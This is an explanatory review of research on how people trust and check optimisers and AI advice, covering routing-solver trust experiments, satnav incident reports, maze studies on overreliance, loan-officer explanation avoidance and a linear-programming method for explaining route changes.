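The researchers prepared the plans in advance so they would know how good each one was. They ran a solver, the part of an optimiser that searches for solutions, for up to 30 minutes on each problem and kept the best plan it found. They ran it again with extra constraints to get one plan 15% worse and another 30% worse.

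The experiments presented these plans as the work of separate solvers. The "good" solver always returned the best plan, the "medium" solver returned the plan whose total distance was 15% longer, and the "poor" solver returned the plan that was 30% longer. Participants rated the quality of each plan. After seeing several plans from one solver, they also rated the solver on seven questions, including how much they trusted it overall. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

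### A line that could only fall

The first experiment had 28 participants. Half counted as experts, meaning they were at least somewhat familiar with optimisation or had come across routing problems before. Everyone judged both the good solver and the poor solver, with and without a display of the solver's progress. In each of these four conditions, they saw two problems with eight customers and two with 15.

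The display replayed the plans the solver had found on the way to its final answer, and a line chart showed the distance of each one. The solver output a new plan only when it was shorter than the previous best, so the line could only fall. Some participants still saw the falling line as a sign of quality. One said the line was "clearly dropping down" and that this convinced them the solver was working properly.

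| Participants who... | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the poor solver more than the good one | 5 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| trusted the poor solver more, experts only | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| rated the poor solver's plans at least as highly as the good solver's | 2 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

With the display, average trust in the poor solver rose until it nearly matched trust in the good one. Trust in the good solver hardly changed, perhaps because it was already close to the top of the scale. The number of experts who preferred the poor solver rose from one to six, so knowing something about optimisation was not much protection. (These experts were mostly students and researchers, and a planner who knew the district might have done better.)

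The display also raised participants' ratings of the poor solver's routes, but that does not fully explain the rise in trust. With the display, only six people rated the poor solver's routes at least as highly as the good solver's, yet 13 trusted the poor solver more. So at least seven people trusted the poor solver more even though they rated its routes lower. They may have thought that a solver that kept improving its answer would do well on future problems.

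Participants felt they understood both solvers better with the display. In the Cologne forecasting experiment, people also felt they understood the averaging method better after an explanation, but they used its advice less. Feeling that one understands a method can evidently go with either more or less trust, and it did not show in either experiment that people could judge the advice.

### What the chart left out

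In trial runs, people were quick to judge a solver by the slope of its line. The researchers therefore adjusted the vertical axis so that the line had a similar slope for every problem and solver, and fell by about a third of the axis's range.

Suppose the good solver shortens its plan from 130 km to 100 km, while the poor solver shortens its plan from 145 km to 130 km. If the good solver's chart runs from 40 km to 130 km and the poor solver's from 100 km to 145 km, each line falls by a third of its chart's height. Participants could still read the distances, but they would struggle to judge a 130 km plan without knowing that 100 km was possible.

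The chart therefore carried little information about quality, and the extra trust must have come largely from seeing steady improvement. The experiment is a good test of how persuasive that can be, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a chart with an ordinary axis. The slope of an unadjusted line would also be a poor guide to quality, since a steep fall may only mean that the first plan was terrible.

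A more useful chart would show how much the plan could still improve. Some solvers can calculate a lower bound, a distance that no valid plan can beat. If the bound is 95 km, a plan of 100 km is at most about 5% longer than the best plan, while a plan of 130 km could be up to 37% longer. Showing this gap would have distinguished the two solvers. However, fast heuristics often provide no bound, and for a large problem the bound may be too low to help much.

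An experiment with language models suggests that traces are not always so misleading. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems. Some participants also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model generated before answering. The paper concludes that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in its figures most of the increase is for correct answers. Participants accepted 76% of the correct answers with the trace and 61% without it, and a little over half of the wrong answers in both cases. These figures are rough because each condition had only 25 people. Still, unlike a falling line, a reasoning trace contains steps that a reader can try to check.

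### Moving customers by hand

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues divided 30 people, again half of them experts, into three groups of ten. They all judged the good, medium and poor solvers on six problems each, with up to five minutes per problem. One group could only look at the plans. Another could drag a customer to a different place in the order or to a different electrician, and the software immediately showed the new distance and marked in red any plan that broke a constraint.

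The remaining group could do the same and also had a re-optimise button for each electrician. Pressing it put that electrician's customers in the best possible order but did not move customers between electricians. The button was grey when no reordering would shorten the route.

Five of the ten participants who could only watch the solver trusted the medium solver more than the good one, while none of the ten who could interact with it did. If five of these 20 people would have trusted the medium solver more whichever group they were in, a random split would have put all five in the group without interaction only about 1.6% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment, although it is one of many comparisons in the paper.

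People needed less help to recognise the poor solver. Even those who could only look at the routes trusted it less, in general, than the other two solvers, and only two of the ten preferred it to the good one. Routes that are 30% too long often look wrong on the map. This makes the first experiment more worrying, because its display nearly removed the difference in trust between solvers that differed just as much in quality.

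The evidence is stronger for the button than for moving customers by hand. People with the button trusted the good solver significantly more, and the medium solver significantly less, than people who could only look. People who moved customers by hand did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. They trusted the good solver significantly more than the medium one, while people who could only look did not, and the authors count this as support for manual changes too. But finding a significant difference within one group and not within another does not establish that the groups differ.

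The button may also have helped because, when lit, it showed participants that a shorter route existed before they had tried anything. A few such signals might be enough to lower someone's opinion of a solver. A company could provide that signal without letting anyone edit the plan, but the experiment can't show how much of the benefit would remain.

### Why a failed attempt is evidence

One participant said they came to believe the solver was good because they had tried and failed to find a better plan. This reasoning is sound if people usually find improvements that exist, and the experiment shows how often participants did.

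| Solver | Plans improved with the button available, of 6 | Plans improved by hand only, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Almost none | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 2.4 |
| Poor | 5 | 3.6 |

The good solver's plans were not quite perfect, since one participant used the button to shorten one of them by 3.8%. When participants improved the poor solver's plans, they shortened them by 10.5% on average. That would reduce a 130 km plan to about 116 km, still 16% longer than the good solver's plan. People could therefore discover that a plan was poor without getting close to the best one.

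A simple calculation shows what a failure to improve a plan should do to someone's opinion of the solver. Suppose a person starts out thinking that the solver is equally likely to be good, medium or poor, and that nobody can improve a good plan. Let m be the chance of missing every improvement in a medium plan, and p the chance of missing every improvement in a poor one. After n failed attempts on n different plans, the chance that the solver is good is

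1 / (1 + mⁿ + pⁿ).

With the button available, people improved three of the six medium plans and five of the six poor ones, so m is 1/2 and p is 1/6. When people worked by hand, m was 3/5 and p was 2/5. The last row of the table uses invented figures for a plan so large that people rarely find an improvement.

| How the person checks | m | p | Chance the solver is good after one failure | After three failures |
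|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the button | 1/2 | 1/6 | 60% | 89% |
| By hand | 3/5 | 2/5 | 50% | 78% |
| By hand, very large plan | 19/20 | 9/10 | 35% | 39% |

The person started at 33%, so a failed attempt with the button is substantial evidence. A failed attempt on the very large plan is almost no evidence, but it may feel just as convincing. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but someone who overlooks one kind of fault will probably overlook it again. Repeated failures are therefore weaker evidence than the table indicates.

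A successful attempt is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because a single shorter plan that meets every constraint proves the recommended plan was not the best, at least by the optimiser's own score.

Finding a better plan is also useful in itself. In *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, Liu and colleagues recommend how to design tools that let people refine an optimiser's model and guide its search. Their user study, on the same type of routing problem, examined solution quality but not trust.

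### Where the check stops working

Trying small changes one at a time can miss a large improvement. Suppose two electricians can each do at most two jobs a day. Two customers live 10 km east of the depot and two live 10 km west. A bad plan gives each electrician one customer on each side, so each drives 40 km. Changing the order of visits makes no difference, so the re-optimise button would be grey for both electricians. Moving a customer from one electrician to the other isn't allowed, because it would give someone three jobs. The plan improves only if the electricians swap one customer each, so that each stays on one side and drives 20 km.

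Anyone can see this on a map with four customers, but with a hundred, a better plan might require moving a dozen of them at once, and each step towards it might look worse or break a constraint. The authors suggest using interaction where people know the problem reasonably well and the objective is well defined. Their own experiments were well within those limits, with at most 15 customers and one number to reduce.

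In an earlier experiment, which Liu and colleagues summarise, eight oncology professionals used an interactive optimiser to place radioactive seeds in the prostate, for a kind of treatment that most of them did not know well. There was some evidence that they came to trust the treatment, but little that they came to trust the solver. A plausible reason is that people learn little from failing to find a sensible alternative if they do not know what one looks like.

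When a plan has several objectives, a person has to decide whether a change improves it before learning anything about the solver. For example, a change might save 3 km but make two customers wait longer. Railway planners face this problem on a much larger scale. *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (Zajic, Hechtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for scheduling locomotives in Austria. The optimiser balances conflicting aims and offers a set of plans, none of which is better than another in every respect. Planners choose one and improve it by swapping the remaining schedules of two equivalent locomotives when they are at the same station. Each swap can create opportunities for others, so there are far too many possible sequences for anyone to try them all.

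The tool ranks possible swaps by their estimated effect and also shows the lower-ranked ones, so a planner can choose one for a reason the ranking doesn't take into account. This could make failure more informative, because trying the most promising swaps without success is a better search than trying swaps at random. The paper reports large savings in time and effort, but some of its authors are planning professionals who contributed to the project, and nobody from outside took part.

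The railway tool also avoids a weakness of the Monash design. After every swap, it simulates the timetable many times with random delays, which the optimiser did not include when it made the plan. A planner can therefore discover that delays would easily disrupt a plan with an excellent score. The Monash software scored every change using the same data and objective that had produced the original plan, so trying out changes would not have revealed a mistake in either.

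### Ratings without consequences

The Monash participants rated their trust but never had to decide whether to use a plan, and mistakes had no consequences for them. The authors warn that their findings may not hold where mistakes have serious consequences. Most participants were in their twenties, and few came from outside universities. These ratings are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a working driver would follow a route.

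There is also no correct level of trust in a solver whose plans are 15% too long, so the experiment could show only whether people ranked the solvers in the right order. A dispatcher whose own plans were usually 25% too long would usually get shorter routes by following the medium solver, and could shorten them further by improving the solver's plans first. But a dispatcher who found a fault in one of the solver's plans and went back to planning by hand would do worse than one who followed the solver without checking. Interaction could therefore make trust more accurate and still lead to worse routes.

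Non-experts spent significantly longer on the plans when they could change them, so checking a plan by changing it suits a planner preparing tomorrow's routes better than a driver about to leave.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 participants to accept or reject plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms, and paid a bonus for correct decisions. A language model, GPT-4o, produced some of the plans, and half of those were wrong. In one condition, participants could pick a step and have the model rewrite the plan from there. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 after the rewrite, compared with 3.85 for the model without this option. Participants made an average of 1.38 correct decisions out of two with the option and 1.52 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

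These results hint that letting people request changes could raise trust without improving judgement. The participants did not make the changes themselves. The same unreliable model rewrote the plan, and they had no score to compare. At Monash, people made a specific change and immediately saw how it affected the distance. If that is what helped them, a chat window that only offers to revise a route would be a poor substitute.

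Nobody seems to have repeated either Monash experiment with working planners or drivers, although the journal received the paper in June 2019. Recent work has mostly addressed other questions. *It Was a Magical Box* (2025) concludes that dialogue with users enables trust and adoption, but it relies on interviews with 15 developers of optimisation models. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) compared the speed and accuracy of people revising work schedules by hand and with an explanatory tool. It counted a schedule as correct if the schedule passed the tool's own checks, so a participant who rightly objected to one of the tool's assumptions could have scored lower than one who accepted it.

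## Maze experiments: when explanations stop people accepting wrong answers

The Monash participants only rated routes, but drivers act on the routes that satellite navigation recommends, which can go wrong. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) searched a database of English-language news published since 2010. They found reports of 158 separate accidents and other serious incidents involving navigation devices, in which 52 people died.

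Ninety of the incidents were crashes, 31 left people stranded or stuck, and 25 were long detours. One group of skiers wanted to go to La Plagne in the Alps but arrived at Plagne, 715 km away. Single-vehicle collisions, often with walls, buildings or low bridges, made up 57% of the crashes, compared with 15% in a representative sample of US police reports.

The researchers could classify the technical cause of about 120 incidents, and 64 of these involved missing or incorrect map data, most often about a road's surface, its width or the height of a bridge. The software could therefore find the best route according to its data and still send a lorry towards a bridge that was too low.

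Drivers who know the area might catch such errors, but 78% of the drivers whose origin the researchers could establish came from elsewhere. One who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". A British family spent four days stuck on an unsealed road in the Australian outback after heavy rain. They had followed the device because they thought it was offering a significant shortcut. They therefore had a reason for taking the route, and it may have been true, but it didn't take the mud into account.

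News reports cannot show how common any of this is. Cases where a driver notices a wrong instruction and ignores it, or follows it and loses five minutes, rarely make the news. Reporters may favour fatal accidents, and 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. Drivers who crash also have some reason to blame the satnav.

Not every incident in the collection involves blind compliance. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal ones, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The collection shows that people sometimes follow absurd directions into danger, but finding out whether an explanation would have stopped them requires an experiment with planted errors.

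### Reasons that made wrong answers more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran such an experiment with written texts in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. An AI model recommended an answer to each. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Participants earned money for correct answers, and in the review tasks they could also earn a bonus, but not by simply copying the AI.

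Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words that had influenced the AI for the reviews, and a short argument for the recommended answer for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

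These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases. Explanations selected by a person did no better overall than those the software generated.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Contrastive explanations could likewise lead people to doubt a recommendation without helping them find a better one.

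The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early on and stopped relying on it.

A highlighted phrase shows what influenced the AI, but not whether the review as a whole is positive. To check that, participants had to read the review, which was their original task. The explanation therefore gave them a reason to agree with the AI without making its answer much easier to check.

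### A path through a wall

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that earlier explanations often failed because they rarely reduced that effort. They tested the idea in five online studies with 731 participants in total, using mazes because they could control the difficulty.

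Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in trial runs. The explanation was a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

Participants practised first, with feedback on whether their answers were right. The main task had 30 mazes, or 15 if the mazes were hard, and no such feedback. The measure was overreliance, which the paper defines as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted. This is very close to blind compliance, but it also counts cases where someone checked the maze and missed the mistake.

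In the main study, 340 people received suggestions either with or without the highlighted line. Half of them solved easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), while the other half solved hard ones (50 by 50). In a follow-up, 170 more people saw the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", and the researchers compared them with those who had seen the line. In another study, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

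| Comparison | Mazes | Change in acceptance of wrong suggestions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, no explanation | – | +3.97 | +2.53 to +5.48 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to +1.68 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to +0.31 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
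| Highlighted line instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Highlighted line instead of written directions | Hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| 50 cents per correct answer instead of one | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation, with pay per answer | Hard | −2.47 | −3.36 to −1.72 |

These changes are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. They are probably log-odds, a scale on which −1.74 would take someone from accepting 50% of wrong suggestions to accepting about 15%, and −0.93 would take them from 50% to about 28%. (The starting figure of 50% is only an illustration.)

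The highlighted line clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers on hard mazes, and did so again when the researchers repeated the comparison with bonuses. It made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes. The line also improved overall accuracy on hard mazes, so people were not simply rejecting every suggestion. The written directions contained the same path but did no better than a suggestion with no explanation at any level of difficulty, presumably because participants had to trace every step themselves.

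Making the mistake more obvious helped further. In one version, the line turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, however, and each person saw only about three wrong suggestions. It is also an odd kind of explanation, because software that can mark its own mistake could correct it instead.

### When is it worth checking?

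Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their account in words, but a simple version of it fits in one line. If q is the chance that a suggestion is wrong, L is what the person loses by accepting a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking, the person checks when

c < qL.

Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five. Accepting every suggestion then costs an average of 10 cents per maze. The table shows invented values, in cents, for the effort of checking.

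| Maze and explanation | Cost of checking | Expected loss from not checking | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, none | 3 | 10 | Checks |
| Easy, highlighted line | 2 | 10 | Checks |
| Hard, none | 25 | 10 | Accepts |
| Hard, written directions | 24 | 10 | Accepts |
| Hard, highlighted line | 6 | 10 | Checks |

All the explanations make checking cheaper, but only the line on the hard maze changes what the person does, because only there does the cost fall from above 10 cents to below it. The reward matters in the same way. At $1.50 per correct answer, the expected loss would be 30 cents and the hard maze would be worth checking even without an explanation. At 25 cents it would be 5 cents, and even the highlighted line would not be worth following. (In reality, many participants checked for no bonus at all, so L must include things like the satisfaction of getting a maze right.)

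The formula implies that the more reliable the software is, the less reason people have to check it. If the AI were wrong only once in 100 mazes, the expected loss would be half a cent, and nobody in the table would check its answers. That is reasonable for a maze, but dangerous when the rare mistake is a road that floods. A driver who has followed a satnav safely for years will put q close to zero, and on an unfamiliar road the only way to check may be to drive down it.

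The person checking also has to bear the loss from a wrong answer. In the example of the house and the clinic, a wrong order of stops adds 6 km to the company's route. A driver whose pay doesn't depend on distance loses much less than the company does, and a driver with a compliance target may lose more by overriding the route than by following it. Changing drivers' incentives may therefore do more to get them to check routes than improving the explanation.

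Checking is also worthless if it cannot reveal the mistake. If d is the chance that a check finds an existing error, the condition becomes c < dqL. In the mazes, d was close to one because the walls were on the screen and the researchers drew each wrong path through a wall. But if an explanation of the van's route uses the same wrong unloading time as the route and doesn't show it, d is zero, and even the quickest check is not worth making.

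An optimiser's errors are rarely as visible as a line through a maze wall, because the software rejects any plan that breaks a constraint it has been given. The closest equivalent to the mazes is a route shown on a map to a driver who knows that a bridge is closed, when the software has no record of the closure. The driver can see at a glance that the route crosses the bridge. If the same route is given as a list of 100 addresses, the driver has to work out which two stops lie on either side of the bridge, much like someone tracing written directions through a maze.

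### How firm is the evidence?

To test the account more directly, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued explanations. They had 76 participants choose between receiving 100 credits with a suggestion alone and fewer credits with a suggestion and an explanation, and adjusted the offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

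People generally placed a higher value on the explanations that had reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. But the sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. People may also have paid for the line because it let them finish sooner, whether or not they used it to catch mistakes.

The researchers had expected the line to help on medium mazes and, when it didn't, suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. They explain the results of Bansal and colleagues similarly, suggesting that reviews were too easy to judge for explanations to save effort, and that the arguments about logic questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but this kind of account can explain any failure afterwards, so researchers need to test it by measuring beforehand how much effort checking takes.

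Participants were not randomly assigned to written directions or highlighted lines, because the group with written directions joined after the other group had finished. The team had also begun two earlier experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia articles, but stopped them when the effect looked small. It may have looked small because participants could skim even the long articles. In trial runs, small changes such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name also affected the results.

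The maze experiments still show that seeing an explanation does not always make people more compliant, and that its format can determine whether they catch a mistake. At Monash, by contrast, a display of the solver's progress led people to trust a poor routing solver, but that display gave them nothing comparable to the maze wall to check the answer against.

### Preferring not to know

Explanations can have drawbacks beyond the effort of reading them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and could see an AI's prediction of whether borrowers would default. Their decisions determined real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender. According to the study's registry entry, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), each participant chose whether to approve one loan or two. Chance determined whether their own pay depended on repayment.

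According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, one group received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and the other could earn a dollar if the borrower repaid. Before deciding, participants chose whether to see the prediction and its explanation. Those whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem also gives this difference as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 45% of the fixed-bonus group and about 54% of the other group avoided the explanation.

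The explanation could be uncomfortable because it might reveal that the AI marked down borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. Chan describes the avoidance of explanations as consistent with wilful ignorance. It faded when he presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests people were avoiding the moral problem rather than the effort of reading.

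Pay had opposite effects in the maze and loan studies. A higher reward made maze participants accept fewer wrong answers, because checking helped them earn it. For the loan officers, the explanation put the reward at risk by giving them a reason to turn down a profitable recommendation. Pay for results therefore encourages checking only when the explanation helps people achieve those results.

This matters for the claim about correction because an operator who learns that an optimiser's objective treats some customers unfairly is well placed to object, but one whose bonus depends on that objective has a reason not to find out. A driver with a compliance target who suspects that the route is wrong could also have a reason not to find out. Chan did not test exactly these cases, and his participants made their choices for a dollar or less.

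In Chan's second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate. He attributes this to a failure to reason contingently, meaning that people did not think through what the explanation might reveal and how they would act in each case. A shop manager might likewise not bother to open a list of the algorithm's inputs. Software that displays the most important missing information by default would not depend on the manager choosing to look.

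According to Altiorem's figures, nearly half of the people with money at stake looked at the explanation. On those figures, Harvard Business School's headline for the research, "When AI Gives Advice, Employees Rarely Ask Why", is too strong. A blog post from June 2026, *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges*, repeats the headline.

### Beyond mazes and loans

Averages across many experiments can mislead about whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and found that the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much better than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading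 them to agree with it more often.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI alone was more accurate.

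That overall figure covers help from AI in general, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. It does suggest that drivers should leave most of a route to the optimiser and need explanations mainly to recognise the few stops where they know better.

Recent papers still disagree about how well explanations stop people accepting wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) calls the research on AI-assisted decisions mixed, and cites a study in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which written explanations supporting the AI's answer caused over-reliance. It therefore proposes showing such explanations only when a person's trust is low, because that person is more likely to reject good advice.

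Experience does not seem to remove the problem. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The study found that recommendations with reasons could lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. The reasons were arguments written by a language model, and evaluators could check them only by going back to the proposal. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, four human experts decided which answers counted as correct, so some of the "worse" decisions may have been reasonable disagreements.

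*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* used the task closest to routing, asking 264 people to find the shortest path through a network. They received a suggested path with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, possibly because they left people some of the work and so made it harder to agree without thinking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note that earlier methods of forcing people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's explanation, also led them to reject more of its correct answers. Participants in that research performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its routing display by asking drivers which they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

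## Computing why a route differs from the usual one

In the hard mazes, people caught more mistakes when they could see the suggested path, because the mistakes were on the path itself. A driver given an unfamiliar route to work can also see the route, but the reason for it is usually on a road that the route avoids. Navigation software may have current data on thousands of delays and closures, most of which did not affect the choice.

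*Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the few road conditions that made a route differ from the usual one. Its motivating example is a street fair 20 blocks away. A driver who cannot see the fair may ignore the detour and end up on a complicated drive around it.

### A crash and some roadworks

Suppose the usual route to work takes 20 minutes and an alternative takes 25. This morning a crash adds 10 minutes to the usual route and roadworks add 4, so the software recommends the alternative. The crash is enough to explain the change, because it alone would make the usual route take 30 minutes. The roadworks are not enough, because with them alone the usual route would take 24 minutes and the software would still recommend it.

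A simpler method would list every delay on the usual route. That list would include the roadworks, but on a long drive it could also include dozens of irrelevant delays. It could omit relevant closures on other routes. For example, if a third route normally takes 22 minutes and is closed today, the driver needs to know about that closure too.

Schild and colleagues define an explanation as a set of delays sufficient to make the recommended route the fastest even if every other road were clear. Ideally the set would be as small as possible, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network. The researchers therefore solve an easier problem, in which an explanation can include only part of a delay.

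### The linear programme

Linear programming finds the values of a set of variables that minimise or maximise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables.

For each road segment e, the software has a travel time fₑ on a clear road and a time tₑ in today's traffic. The programme chooses wₑ, the travel time that the explanation uses for that segment. It also chooses a number dᵢ for each junction i, which works like a clock reading on the way from the start. The programme is to

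minimise Σ pₑ(wₑ − fₑ),

subject to:

- fₑ ≤ wₑ ≤ tₑ for every segment e
- dⱼ − dᵢ ≤ wₑ for every segment e from junction i to junction j
- dⱼ − dᵢ = wₑ for every such segment on the recommended route

The first condition lets the explanation use all, part or none of a real delay, but never an invented one. The other two ensure that no other route is faster than the recommended one. Adding up the differences in clock readings along any route gives the reading at the destination minus the reading at the start, so the total is the same for every route. This total equals the travel time on the recommended route, and on any other route it is at most that route's own travel time.

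The quantity to minimise is the total delay used, with each minute on segment e weighted by pₑ. The explanation consists of the segments where wₑ is greater than fₑ.

In the example, the programme requires at least five minutes of delay on the usual route to make the two routes equal. The prices determine where those minutes come from.

| Delay used in the explanation | Usual route (min) | Is the alternative at least as fast? | Total if every minute costs 1 | Total if every full delay costs 1 |
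|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks, 4 min | 24 | No | – | – |
| Crash, 5 min | 25 | Yes | 5 | 0.5 |
| Crash, 1 min, and roadworks, 4 min | 25 | Yes | 5 | 1.1 |
| Crash, 10 min, and roadworks, 4 min | 34 | Yes | 14 | 2 |

If every minute has the same weight, the second and third rows tie, and the explanation might include the roadworks unnecessarily. If pₑ is 1/(tₑ − fₑ), a full delay adds 1 to the total however long it is, so the total roughly counts the delays used. The crash alone then has the lowest total. Those weights made the researchers' algorithm slow, so in their tests they used 1 + 10fₑ/tₑ, with the fraction rounded down. This also gives a minute less weight where the delay is severe.

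The method tends to select bottlenecks. If several slow streets lead to one slow bridge, an explanation could use the delays on every street or the delay on the bridge, and the method favours the bridge because it needs only one delay. In an example from Seattle, it selects the traffic on the Route 520 bridge as the reason for taking the I-90 motorway.

### Real maps with invented traffic

General-purpose solvers do not work well on road networks of this size, so Schild and colleagues wrote a faster algorithm for their programme. They tested it on maps of Washington State (7.4 million road segments) and the German state of Baden-Württemberg (6.4 million). They sampled 700 pairs of starting points and destinations, between 1 and 120 miles apart in a straight line.

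The researchers used real maps with invented traffic. In one type of test, they closed an important stretch of the fastest route and found the next fastest route, either once or nine times. In the other, they slowed every segment of the fastest route by 10% and repeated this nine times. They also doubled the travel times on other roads to see whether irrelevant delays would appear in the explanations.

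The baseline used for comparison starts with clear roads, adds every delay on the fastest route, and finds the new fastest route, repeating this until the recommended route is the fastest. Its explanation lists every delay it has added, which in the commuting example would include both the crash and the roadworks.

The researchers proved that after a single closure, every segment in their explanation also appears in the baseline's. They proved the same for several closures, but only under conditions that their own tests did not meet. One condition was that the closures were the only delays on the routes involved.

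In tests where the closures were the only delays on those routes, both methods always listed only closed segments. When every road had some delay, the baseline never did this, but the new method did in every case with one closure and in 93.5% to 100% of cases with nine, depending on region and distance. These figures exclude pairs where the closures overlapped or cut off the destination, which made up as much as a quarter of a group.

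In the tests with many small delays, the typical explanation contained between 7% and 11% of the slowed segments, though one contained 92.5%. Even a tenth could be a long list on a 100-mile drive, unless many of the segments belong to the same road. Speed should not be a problem, since each explanation took 50 milliseconds on a laptop processor when the researchers restricted the Seattle searches to the relevant part of the map.

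### Is the explanation faithful to the choice?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the optimiser's choice. The linear programme guarantees only that the listed delays would justify the recommended route if all other roads were clear. It treats the recommended route itself as clear too, since removing its delays makes it easier to justify. The explanation can therefore mislead when the alternative also has traffic, as in the commuting example.

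| Alternative today (min) | Usual route today (min) | Is the recommendation right? | Explanation from the programme | Explanation using today's times for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 | Yes | Crash | Crash |
| 32 | 34 | Yes | Crash | Crash and roadworks |
| 40 | 34 | No | Crash | None possible |

In the second row, the roadworks matter because without them the usual route would take 30 minutes and be faster than the alternative. The programme leaves them out of its explanation because it assumes that the alternative takes 25 minutes. In the third row, faulty software has recommended the slower route, and the programme still produces a plausible reason for taking it.

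Schild and colleagues assume that the recommended route is the fastest in today's traffic, so they did not intend their method for the case in the third row, which matters most for blind compliance. A possible remedy, shown in the last column, is to fix the recommended route's travel times at today's values. The programme would then have no solution for the wrong route, and the software could report that instead of a reason.

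This remedy would not catch errors in the map or the traffic data, because the explanation and the route both rely on them. The explanation would at least show the driver which road the software has marked as blocked, and someone who has just driven along that road could object.

A sufficient explanation can also leave out a delay that would have been enough on its own. Suppose that, instead of the roadworks, a flood adds 8 minutes to the usual route. The crash and the flood each justify the detour, but the programme would list only the crash because it gives a slightly lower objective value. A driver who hears on the radio that the crash has cleared might then return to the usual route, which still takes 28 minutes.

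The flood would appear in the answer to the opposite question: what would have to change for the usual route to be the fastest? Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) had already computed such answers in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, using a method that finds the fewest changes to closures, congestion, speed limits and one-way rules that would make the driver's own route the best.

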